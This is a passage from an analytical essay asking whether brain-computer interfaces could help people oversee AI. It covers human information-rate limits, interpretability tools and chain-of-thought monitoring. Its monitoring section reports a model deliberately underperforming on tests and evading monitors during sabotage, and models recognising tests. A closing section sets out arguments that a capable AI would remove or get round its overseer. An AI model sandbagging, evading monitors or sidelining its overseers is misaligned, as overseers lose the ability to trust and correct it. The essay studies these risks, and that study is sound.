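Writing to the brain would matter more if it could add knowledge or skill without the person having to learn it. Jiang argues that a pianist's skill could not be transferred this way, because the pattern of activity in the pianist's cortex fits that pianist's hands, muscles and sense of touch, and depends on corrections learned over years of hitting wrong notes. If it were copied into another brain, it would send commands suited to someone else's fingers. Jiang thinks stimulation could speed up practice, such as by giving richer feedback, but could not replace it. The argument applies only to bodily skills, and Jiang leaves open whether a device might one day write facts or abstract concepts directly.

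For Ines, facts and concepts matter most. She needs to understand the AI's forecast to judge an undersea cable, but she doesn't need better coordination. A similar difficulty arises here because one person's understanding of a cable presumably depends on what else they know, just as a pianist's skill depends on their hands. But nobody has shown that this difficulty is as hard to overcome.

### A limit of about ten bits per second

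Neuralink's implant collects about 200 million bits per second from its 1,024 electrodes and can send about a million of them by Bluetooth, according to ElonX. Only about ten bits per second end up as useful cursor control. One explanation is that the decoder wastes nearly all the data, in which case better engineering could greatly raise the output. Zheng and Meister's work suggests another explanation, that the person is supplying only about ten bits per second.

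In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being," Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister start with an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute. That is about ten characters per second, or ten bits per second at one bit per character. They told The Transmitter that in the next second the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters, and choosing one of 1,000 takes about ten bits. The calculation ignores how hard she hits the keys and when she blinks, because neither changes the text. It also assumes that she uses the predictability of English, as typists seem to do, since they slow down dramatically when copying random letters.

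Perhaps her fingers are holding her back. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked for activities in which people take in information before acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so knowing which one it is takes 65 bits. In a recent world record of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking, which gives 65 / 5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits per second. If hands were the bottleneck, competitors should take in the cube much faster than they turn it, but they typically spend about as long on each.

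Memory contests give similar results. The 2018 record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards was 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so memorising one means taking in about 226 bits, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. The record for memorising ones and zeros in five minutes is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10 bits per second, and top Tetris players about 7.

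One of the eye's colour-sensitive cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has six million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. Human behaviour uses about one bit for every hundred million that come in. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit around ten bits per second, as much as a whole person does, and they have no explanation for why a person with billions of neurons transmits so little.

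The figure of ten bits per second is only approximate. The paper also lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects in half-second glimpses, and 39 for speech measured across 17 languages, which is three times its estimate for listening to a lecture. Musk told Fridman that he listens to podcasts at up to double speed, so normal speech evidently doesn't use all of a listener's capacity. An interface might therefore increase the rate somewhat, perhaps by a factor of five, but Musk is hoping for a factor of 100,000.

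### Objections to the limit

The best-known criticism is that Zheng and Meister leave out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics estimates that describing a person's posture takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second, assuming that 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and the brain updates them ten times a second.

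That calculation has the same flaw as counting the keys on a keyboard. It assumes that each joint can take any position, regardless of where the other joints are and where it was a tenth of a second earlier. But a straight knee will still be nearly straight a tenth of a second later, and during a walk its next position is easy to predict. The true figure must be lower, though it could still be well above ten. Even that would not help Musk much, because the signals that stop Ines from falling over carry no information about what she wants from an AI. Sauerbrei agreed with Zheng and Meister about conscious tasks, calling their argument "pretty airtight" in the part of the interview that the blog New Savanna (2024) reproduces.

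Another objection is that people take in much more than they can report. Zheng and Meister answer some versions of it convincingly. An artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight seems to have a photographic memory, but even if he had correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in only about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or four per second. They are less convincing about unconscious learning. They cite experiments in which kittens grew up seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical. The kittens' brains adapted to a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning that takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But a narrower range of angles is unusually easy to summarise. A child who learns to recognise every face in her village has stored far more than two bits, much of which she could never put into words.

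Zheng and Meister measured tasks with correct answers, which people can only give through behaviour, so their measurements would miss a much faster stream of thoughts that never affected what people did. Jiang accepts that the size of any such stream is an open empirical question. Suppose Ines can picture a stranger's face that she would need an hour to describe to a police artist. A device that read the image from her visual cortex could convey it in seconds. Such gains seem possible and could be large for some tasks. They might also be smaller than she expects, because people overestimate how much detail they see. A reader who fixes their eyes on one letter of this sentence can make out only a few letters on either side.

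Jiang doubts that a stream of intentions thousands of times faster than behaviour exists, because brains evolved to control bodies. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their electrical rhythms run at similar speeds. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles may explain this, since muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals and commands have to arrive at a pace that muscles can follow. If he is right, bypassing the body would not reveal a faster mind. This is speculative, and it explains why the brain might be no faster than it needs to be but doesn't prove that it can't be faster.

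A brain could also get more done by thinking several things at once. Meister told Scientific American that there would be less of a puzzle if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at ten bits per second, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who did not work on the paper, said that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". An AI connected to Ines could easily pursue 1,000 lines of thought, but they would be the AI's thoughts, and she could still direct them at only about ten bits per second.

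If the limit is how fast people think, more electrodes will mostly improve accuracy. Jiang expects substantial early improvements, because implants bypass damaged nerves and richer recordings make it easier to detect a faint intention in a noisy brain. After that, gains depend more on how fast the person forms intentions. Jiang relates a joke by Zheng and Meister that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might eventually be as fast as making a phone call. Arbaugh's record is consistent with this. He came close to a mouse user's speed with about 150 working electrodes, so the other 870 could have added little, at least for moving a cursor.

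### Musk's megabit

Musk told Fridman that Neuralink would soon reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and that "maybe if five years from now, we might be at a megabit" (a million bits), which he described as faster than anyone could communicate by typing or speaking. Going from 10 bits per second to a million in five years would be a 100,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings, one every 3.6 months.

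On that schedule, Neuralink's volunteers should have reached about 300 bits per second by January 2026. That month, the company claimed just over 10. The best score by a person with paralysis rose from 0.93 bits per second in 2015 to 9.51 in 2024, doubling about every 2.7 years, but much of that gain came from closing the gap with an ordinary computer mouse. Even if the trend somehow continued past the speed of a healthy hand, reaching a megabit per second would take about 45 years.

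Progress in recording has also been slower than Musk's forecast requires. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Seventeen doublings at that rate would take more than a century. Neuralink hopes to go much faster. McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, a newsletter survey of the field, lists the company's targets as more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028, compared with 1,024 now. If it meets them all, and if a user's output rises in proportion to the number of channels, which is a very generous assumption, 25,000 channels would give about 240 bits per second. A megabit per second would take 100 million channels, about half the number of fibres joining the two halves of the brain.

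The implant in Arbaugh's head can already transmit about a megabit of raw data per second. But Musk was talking about communication, and at five bits a word, a person communicating at that rate would have to compose 200,000 words every second, enough for two novels. Musk concedes that people with faster links would probably become "far more verbose", much as programmers stopped economising when computer memory became cheap. An implant could send 200,000 words a second if an AI wrote them from a short prompt in Ines's head, but the text would give the AI at the other end only about ten bits of information about what Ines wanted. Much of the rest would reflect how the first AI writes.

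## Would a faster link help with neural networks nobody can read?

With a faster link, Ines could tell the AI more about what she wants. But to oversee it, she needs information from the AI about what it is doing and why. A fast enough link would let people understand neural networks if slow communication were the only obstacle.

### Copying, translating and judging

To oversee a network from the inside, someone has to copy the numbers out of it, translate them into concepts people understand, and judge whether the reasoning is good. A faster link would speed up the copying, which engineers can already do completely.

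GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, and for every token each layer passes on 12,288 activations (the numbers a network produces in response to a particular input). That makes 96 × 12,288 ≈ 1.18 million numbers per token, or about 19 million bits at 16 bits each. At 50 tokens a second, the total is about 940 million bits per second, less than a tenth of what a 10-gigabit network cable can carry. All the activations for a thousand-word answer would take up about 3 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Larger models produce more activations, but the computers that run them have to move those numbers around anyway.

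A person can't take in nearly this much. At 45 bits per second, the top of the range for reading English, Ines would need nearly five days to receive the 1.18 million numbers for a single token. The megabit link that Musk hopes for would deliver them in 19 seconds, but they would be unlabelled, so she would still know nothing more about the cable.

More bandwidth would not help her without a way to translate those 1.18 million numbers. If software could reduce them to "the AI is worried about storms", she could read the result on a screen and would need much less bandwidth.

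Ines would still have to judge what she read. Suppose a perfect translator reveals that the AI gives the cable an 80% chance of success because ships rarely anchor near the route and repair crews are cheap this year. She would understand every word but not know whether those facts justify 80% or only 60%. To find out, she might look up shipping records, call an engineer and think it over. If the whole check takes 100 minutes and she spends 20 of them reading, an infinitely fast link would cut the total to 80 minutes, making her only 1.25 times as fast.

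### What researchers can translate

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two new methods of translation in 2026. In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) described patterns of activity that a model is ready to put into words. The researchers found these patterns with the Jacobian lens, a tool that measures how an activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). If strengthening a pattern tends to make the model talk about storms, researchers can label it "storm" and look for it even in answers that never mention the weather.

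These patterns are only a small part of the network's activity. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the work, compares them to the thoughts that people can describe and reason with, as opposed to the brain activity that controls posture and breathing. The lens therefore leaves most of the processing untranslated, and a harmful tendency might lie there. A label also leaves out how concepts relate to each other. If "storm" and "insurance" are both active, the AI may have concluded that insurance covers the storm risk or that it doesn't.

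Whole sentences can express such relations. In May, Anthropic had published natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English descriptions. Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026), an article written by an AI, reports that the descriptions exposed reasoning Claude never put into words and signs that it could tell when it was being tested. But fluent descriptions are easy to believe, and nobody knows what a network's activations mean as directly as the user of a speech implant knows what he meant to say. Researchers have to test a description indirectly, for example by altering the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

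*J-Space* (2026), a commentary on the Hugging Face website, says that researchers have claimed to read a language model's mind several times already. An earlier Anthropic study, for instance, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its poetry and worked through several hidden steps of reasoning. These advances were useful, but researchers still can't fully explain why a large model reached a particular conclusion. The main difficulty was working out what the activations meant, and a faster connection to the researchers' brains would not have removed it.

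### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many models do some of the translating themselves. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which go back into the network as input for the next step. Overseers can read this text or have software read it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught them if it had been running, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

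Davies and Bearman list five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work. The model must need to write its reasoning down, people must be able to read the text, and the text must match what the network computed. The monitor must notice harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must reveal more than watching the model's actions would. If Ines were the monitor, a faster link might help her notice more, but it would not make the text more readable or accurate.

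Developers reported in 2026 that these conditions were getting harder to meet. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company saw no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. It still concluded that researchers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Monitorability fell at most output lengths, according to the model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its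 new Astra model*.

Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was harder to monitor than earlier ones, but that its chain of thought was still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies published measurements for all five conditions. The companies also used their own private tests, so outsiders can't easily repeat the results or compare models.

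Part of the trouble may be that models need to write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI said Astra can do far more tasks than its predecessors without any chain of thought. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that part of Astra is a looped Transformer, a network that passes its output through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and some of his colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of this design to keep the reasoning legible. Davies and Bearman say OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the method further.

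Even a model that needs to write its reasoning down may leave out what matters. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found such failures in models with up to 31 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The experiments involved only harmless behaviours, so they don't show how often a model would omit something dangerous. Extra reading speed should help an overseer most with chains of thought, because they are already in words, but they are becoming a less reliable guide.

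### What speed could add

A faster link would still be useful in some situations, such as when a translation is good but very long. Suppose software attached twenty labels to each token the AI produced. A thousand-word answer has about 1,250 tokens, so it would come with 25,000 labels, which Ines would need about 104 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. An interface that let her take them in ten times as fast would reduce this to about ten minutes. Software could pick out the important labels instead, but then she would have to trust its choice.

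Speed also matters if the AI keeps acting while Ines checks its work, because she may have very little time. OpenAI has software that monitors Astra when it uses tools, and a similar system might flag one of the AI's payments for her to review seconds before it goes through. An interface might let her read the explanation in time. But the fund could get the same protection by holding every flagged payment until she answers. An interface would therefore be most valuable when waiting is dangerous, such as when an AI is defending a power grid against an attack.

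A faster link might also allow richer feedback. A thumbs-down gives the AI one bit of information, but if Ines can point to the faulty step in a thousand-step argument, she gives it about ten. The extra information would help whoever was correcting the system. But she could also point with a mouse, and finding the faulty step would take her much longer than pointing to it, so a faster link would save her little time.

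The loop Neuralink has described would mostly speed up what the person sends. DJ Seo, the company's president, hopes users will be able to talk to AI models "at the speed of thought" and hear the replies through their AirPods, according to Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*. Ines could ask the AI more questions that way, but she would hear its explanations no faster than she can through earphones now.

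### Learning to sense a network

A more ambitious idea is that people might not need a translation into words. A baby learns what the signals from her eyes mean without anyone labeling them. If an interface fed a network's activity into Ines's cortex for long enough, she might learn to perceive it directly. She might then notice the AI bluffing much as she notices that a friend is upset.

Experiments on sensory substitution, in which a device delivers information from one sense through another, make this idea more plausible. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported that blind people had learned to recognise objects using a television camera connected to 400 vibrating points in the back of a chair. With practice, they perceived the objects as in front of them instead of on their skin. It was important that they moved the camera themselves. Peter Meijer's vOICe system, introduced in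 1992, turns images into sound, using pitch for height and loudness for brightness, and some blind people have learned to recognise objects with it.

People may even be able to acquire a sense that humans lack. In 2005 German researchers reported on volunteers who had spent six weeks wearing a belt that always vibrated on the side facing north. Some said it had changed how they experienced space.

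These results suggest that an adult brain can learn an unfamiliar code if the code stays the same and the person can act and find out what changes. Ines could act on a network by altering its input and feeling the effect, as the blind volunteers did by moving their camera. But the volunteers were perceiving cups and telephones, which they already knew by touch, while nothing in Ines's experience corresponds to the state of a network halfway through a calculation.

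The devices also carried very little information. To present one token of GPT-3's activity on a grid of 400 points, a designer would have to combine about 3,000 numbers into each point. The designer would be deciding which differences Ines could feel, so some translation would have to happen before any signal reached her brain. Learning can be slow even with a simple signal. People who wore a wristband that turned sound into vibration took about a month to tell three sounds apart with 70% accuracy, where guessing would have scored 33%.

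Ines would also need examples to learn from. A blind volunteer who mistakes a cup for a telephone can discover the mistake by picking it up, but Ines has no similar way to discover that she has mistaken a lie for an honest answer. Researchers could build models that deceive people in known ways and let her practise on those. But they could train software on the same examples in much less time, and both she and the software might miss unfamiliar kinds of deception. If the developer replaced the model, the code could change and she might have to start again.

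None of this proves that such a sense is impossible, and researchers could look for it without surgery. They could send a network's activity to a vibrating vest and see whether wearers learned to detect the network's mistakes, and whether they caught any that software missed. Success would be the best reason so far to think that a brain link could help people understand a network, though it would also suggest that they could start with a vest instead of an implant. If the vest didn't work, a richer signal from an implant still might.

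### Whether merging is only faster interaction

A new sense would best answer niplav's objection that merging is mostly just faster interaction, because it would let people do something they can't do at a keyboard. niplav concedes that even without one, enough extra speed can amount to a difference in kind. For example, someone with time to read a whole contract before signing it is in a very different position from someone who can only skim it. But the extra time helps only if the reader understands contracts, and niplav expects AI systems to use increasingly alien abstractions that someone will have to translate into human concepts. If so, translation will get harder as AI becomes more capable, which is also when people will most want extra speed.

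Tom Oxley, the neurologist who co-founded the brain-computer interface company Synchron, also thinks these interfaces can't solve AI alignment. He told the journalist Natasha Robinson in June 2025 that "the problem isn't bandwidth, it's behavioural control". In *The brain implant revolution is here* (Robinson, 2025), he argues that AI is improving exponentially, while human thought has biological limits however much anyone enhances it. People will therefore never fully understand everything an AI produces, he says, and they need alignment methods that work without that understanding. He thinks safety depends on governance and oversight.

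Oxley has a commercial reason to play down bandwidth, since the Stentrode records from inside a blood vessel and picks up much less than Neuralink's threads do. But he also has a commercial reason to exaggerate what interfaces can do for humanity, and here he plays it down. His argument is sound up to a point. If an AI behaves well only when someone understands each of its decisions, no link will be fast enough once the AI makes millions of them. But the oversight he recommends also requires people to understand at least which behaviour to test for and when to shut a system down, and a faster link might help a little with that.

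### An extra network in between

Connecting Ines to the AI would also give her another network to oversee. Software would have to turn the AI's activity, or a translation of it, into stimulation that her brain could use. Like the translator between linked brains, this software would very likely be a neural network that nobody could read. Companies are already moving towards larger networks for these interfaces. Robinson reports that Synchron and the chipmaker Nvidia are building Chiral, an AI model that learns directly from brain recordings. In the same article, Nita Farahany, a legal scholar who works with Oxley on ethics, asked how anyone can make sure such an interface is faithful to its user.

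*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes oversight as a series of steps from the network's computation to its written reasoning and then to the monitor, with limits at every step. A brain interface would add another step. Suppose an account of the AI's reasoning is correct 95% of the time, and the interface conveys it correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the user receives a correct account 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of the time, so the share of misleading accounts rises from 5% to almost 10%.

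A decoder nobody can read can still be safe. A cursor decoder does one narrow job, and a user who sees the cursor go the wrong way can correct it. Ines could similarly compare some of what she receives through the implant with a written version on a screen. That would reveal frequent errors, but it could easily miss a rare one that affected only the most important decisions. To check everything, she would have to read it all on the screen, which would make the implant unnecessary.

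### A limit on consent

Oxley says that human thought has biological limits, and one researcher has tried to express a related limit mathematically. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, asks how much a person with an interface can authentically consent to. The model assumes that the brain itself must do any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid. A machine can help, but the brain has to handle whatever passes between them:

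I_BMI = g(Φ_H, I_flow), with I_flow ≤ Φ_H

therefore I_BMI ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H)

Φ_H is the processing capacity of the natural brain, I_flow is the information that the brain and the machine have to exchange, and I_BMI is how much processing for consent the person can manage per unit of time. The function g is unspecified, except that it rises when either of its inputs rises. The machine's capacity doesn't appear in the final expression, so improving the machine can't raise the limit. For example, if the brain's capacity is 10 units and g adds its two inputs, I_BMI can't exceed 20 units, whether the machine can process a hundred units or a billion.

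The inequality follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions are open to doubt. Someone who thinks a device can be part of a person's mind would deny that all the crucial processing has to happen in the brain. Kitamura also allows users to get around the limit by adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In the model, this tissue counts as part of the user's brain, so her capacity for consent grows with it. It isn't obvious why a decision worked out in laboratory-grown tissue should be more authentically hers than one worked out on a chip. Kitamura warns that larger organoids might threaten the user's identity.

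The model also measures only how much information Ines handles. Ten vital facts about the cable might take as much effort to process as ten trivial ones, but the vital ones would let her give much better consent. A machine that chose facts well could therefore help her without exceeding the limit. She could also consent to a policy covering thousands of later decisions.

Kitamura then draws a stronger conclusion than the inequality supports. He first says that an interface can expand a person's total processing capacity without any effective limit. Later he treats the limit on consent as a limit on capability, and concludes that interfaces alone will eventually fail to keep people competitive with AI. The model implies only that, to keep up, a joined system would have to do things its user had no capacity to consent to. That warning is reasonable, but the paper offers no data for the model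 and no way to measure any of its quantities.

### How much time a faster overseer would gain

Even if an interface made people better overseers, AI would keep improving. niplav pointed out that a twofold advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. One way to estimate how long that would take is to track the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length by the time a skilled person would need. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months.

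Suppose the work of overseeing an AI grows in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do, and an interface makes the overseer k times as fast. The AI has to double log₂ k times to cancel the advantage, so:

months gained = 4 × log₂ k

An overseer who becomes twice as fast gains 4 months. One who becomes ten times as fast, which is 3.32 doublings, gains about 13 months. The 100,000-fold increase in bandwidth that Musk hopes for would gain about five and a half years, but only if all the extra bandwidth turned into better oversight. Ines spends 80 of her 100 minutes thinking and investigating, which a faster link wouldn't shorten, so she would become at most 1.25 times as fast and gain less than six weeks.

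These figures depend on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR's own estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days, which would reduce the gain from a tenfold speed-up to about ten months. At the slower pace METR found for 2019 to 2025, roughly seven months per doubling, the gain would be almost two years.

AI developers could use interfaces too, as niplav points out. If faster researchers shortened the doubling time from four months to three, AI would double four times a year instead of three. The extra doubling would cancel a twofold advantage in oversight within a year. Overseers would gain an advantage only if they got interfaces before developers did or benefited more from them.

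Task length is only a rough guide to how much work it takes to oversee an AI. An AI might spend the equivalent of a month on a mathematical proof that software can check in minutes, whereas a five-minute message meant to persuade a minister could take days to assess. The number of copies also matters, because a company that runs ten times as many copies of the AI on tasks of the same length has ten times as much work to check.

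Longer tasks may also be disproportionately hard to check. If an overseer must check that each step of a plan is consistent with every other step, a 10-step plan has 45 pairs to compare and a 20-step plan has 190. Doubling the length then roughly quadruples the work, so an overseer who is twice as fast gains only about two months. AI systems that people trust could do much of the checking. They could also improve along with the systems they monitored, whereas an implant would give an overseer only a fixed increase in speed until someone built a better one.

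## Who would steer a joined human and AI

An implant might help Ines keep pace with an AI for a few months or years. After that, being joined to it would protect her pensioners only if she could still decide what the joined system did. One way to find out is to ask whose aim determines the outcome when hers and the AI's differ.

The AI estimates that investing $100 million in the undersea cable would bring an average gain of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = $60 million, so an AI trained to maximise average returns would invest. Ines would refuse, because she thinks a one-in-five chance of losing everything is too great for people with no other income, so if the fund invests anyway, the AI is steering.

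Cases where Ines and the AI agree don't show which of them is in charge, so years of agreement wouldn't prove that she was. Counting disagreements can also mislead, since she might win ninety-nine small ones and lose the one that ruins the fund. The test must also use the aim she held before the AI could change it by anything except good reasons. Otherwise an AI that stimulated her brain until she approved would seem to be following her.

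niplav gives three reasons to expect that a much more capable AI would do the steering. The human would be the slowest part of the system, so systems without one would win. An AI with different aims would gain by removing her or getting round her. And if the link could write to her brain, the AI could influence her in a way that evolution never prepared people to resist. Nobody has joined a person to such an AI, so the evidence comes from weaker systems, starting with interfaces that already share control with their users.

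### Sharing control with a copilot

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an experiment with four people, one of them a man paralysed from the waist down. Each wore an EEG cap, and a decoder turned the signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. An AI copilot used the decoded movements and a camera to infer the person's target and help them reach it. In one task, participants moved the cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. In the other, they used the arm to move four blocks to designated places.

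The copilot made the three participants without paralysis 2.1 times as fast at reaching targets and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces: Converging Frontiers in Neural Signal Decoding and Flexible Bioelectronics Integration*. He couldn't finish the arm task without the copilot, but with it he succeeded in 93% of his attempts and finished in about six and a half minutes.

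His unaided cursor speed was about 26% of his speed with the copilot, so roughly three-quarters of his performance depended on its help. With the arm, all of his performance depended on it. But these figures don't measure who was steering. Picking one of eight targets takes only three bits, and if those bits came from him, the cursor was going where he wanted, however much of the path the copilot supplied. He would then have been steering in the same sense as a taxi passenger who gives an address.

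Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), thinks such help makes the interface less tiring without taking control away from the user. He also calls the study a preliminary proof of concept, with a single patient and tasks that weren't designed to resemble daily life. A more important limit here is that the experimenters chose the goals and the copilot's only purpose was to help people reach them, so the user and the copilot never had conflicting aims.

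Even a helpful copilot can override its user by guessing wrong. Suppose a copilot has learned that people reach for the nearer of two cups 90% of the time, and today the user wants the farther one. His noisy brain signal favours the farther cup by 4 to 1. Combining the signal with the learned pattern gives odds of 4 × (10/90), or about 0.44 to 1, which is a 31% chance that he wants the farther cup, so the copilot reaches for the nearer one. If a better recording favoured the farther cup by 20 to 1, the chance would rise to 69% and the copilot would reach for the farther cup. This supports part of Musk's case, because a clearer signal gives a person more control over an AI, but only if the AI is trying to follow that signal.

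Designers have been moving control towards the machine. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes devices ranging from those that only pass sensor readings to the user to those that are semi-autonomous. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, an editorial, reports that people who set goals and let robots work out the movements had less work to do and lost no accuracy. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct control by the brain, but that users preferred more control.

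How much control people feel they have is a separate matter. In 2022 Andrea Serino and colleagues studied a man with paralysed limbs whose implant decoded the hand movements he attempted and triggered them by stimulating his forearm muscles. They sometimes made the feedback contradict his attempt, and asked him whether he had caused the movement. He had a stronger sense of causing it when the feedback matched his attempt, and activity in his motor cortex carried information about that feeling. This was one person making simple hand movements. But if the feeling depends on getting the expected result, a copilot that usually delivers that result will leave the user feeling in control, whichever of them produced it. Ines would be less likely to notice an AI that made the decision before she formed an expectation than one that openly defied her.

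It is also unclear which of a user's brain signals should count. Erler and Müller ask whether someone is fully responsible for a harmful command triggered by an automatic thought that they had little or no control over. A device that acted on every flash of annoyance would be responding to signals that don't reflect the user's aims.

### The human as the slow part

Once an AI is better than Ines at most of what a task requires, she holds the joined system back, and niplav thinks AI-only systems might then outcompete it.

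The argument assumes that Ines has to take part in most decisions, that her involvement makes the system perform worse on balance, and that rivals are free to leave humans out. How quickly she would lose also depends on the gap in growth rates. If a fund run by AI alone grows 10% a year and the fund run by Ines's joined system grows 8%, the AI's fund will be about 1.4 times as large as hers after twenty years, and hers could easily survive. If the AI's fund grows 30% a year, it will be about 41 times as large.

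Experiments on human-AI teams bear on the second assumption. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever partner was better alone.

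The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments that found both patterns with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

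Later work qualifies the average loss but doesn't overturn it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined an almost entirely new set of experiments, with generative AI, and found a loss of 0.35. The uncertainty range for that estimate, 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps the earlier range of 0.07 to 0.39, so the loss hasn't clearly grown. The new estimate rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results they collected, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

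When a team is less accurate than its AI alone, the person is still helping to steer it. Without the person's influence, the team would score exactly what the AI scores. The team that got 69% on hotel reviews did worse than the AI because people changed some of its answers. These studies therefore show why an employer might want to remove the person from the team, but they provide no evidence about an AI seizing control from her.

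Other experiments do show people deferring to AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes one in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and between 20% and 45% of the time when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, recruiters given a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. So even without an implant or manipulation, a person who formally has the final say can let the machine decide. Better AI may make this more common, because checking seems less worthwhile when the advice is usually right.

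Chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine had mattered more than skill at chess. Mixed teams were still winning such events in 2014. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person can rarely improve on their moves. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use these programs, nearly all games end in draws.

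So people still had something to add for more than fifteen years after a machine beat the world champion. That period could be much shorter in fields where AI is improving faster. Chess also differs from running a pension fund because its rules fix the aim, so nobody has to tell a chess program whether to prefer a safe draw to a risky win. Someone does have to tell the fund's AI how much risk the pensioners should bear, and Ines could do that even if she is slow at analysis.

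Dividing the work might therefore let Ines keep her own part of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory, and that experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. In their earlier survey, only three experiments had fixed the division in advance. If Ines sets the limits on risk once a month and the AI makes the trades, she hardly slows it down. But she has to rely on the AI to stay within her limits when she isn't looking.

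The other reply is a law that requires a human decision. If no fund may invest without one, rivals can't get ahead by dropping the human. Such a law works best where a regulator can inspect every competitor, and badly when a competitor can move abroad. It also can't make people think before they decide. Ines could comply by approving each proposal as soon as it arrived, and competition would push her to do so.

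### The incentive to remove the human

Competition could remove Ines even if the AI had no aims of its own. niplav's second argument assumes that the AI has aims and is a maximizer, meaning it always picks the action it expects to score highest by its own standard, however small the gain. If Ines wants something else and can interfere with such a system, she lowers its score.

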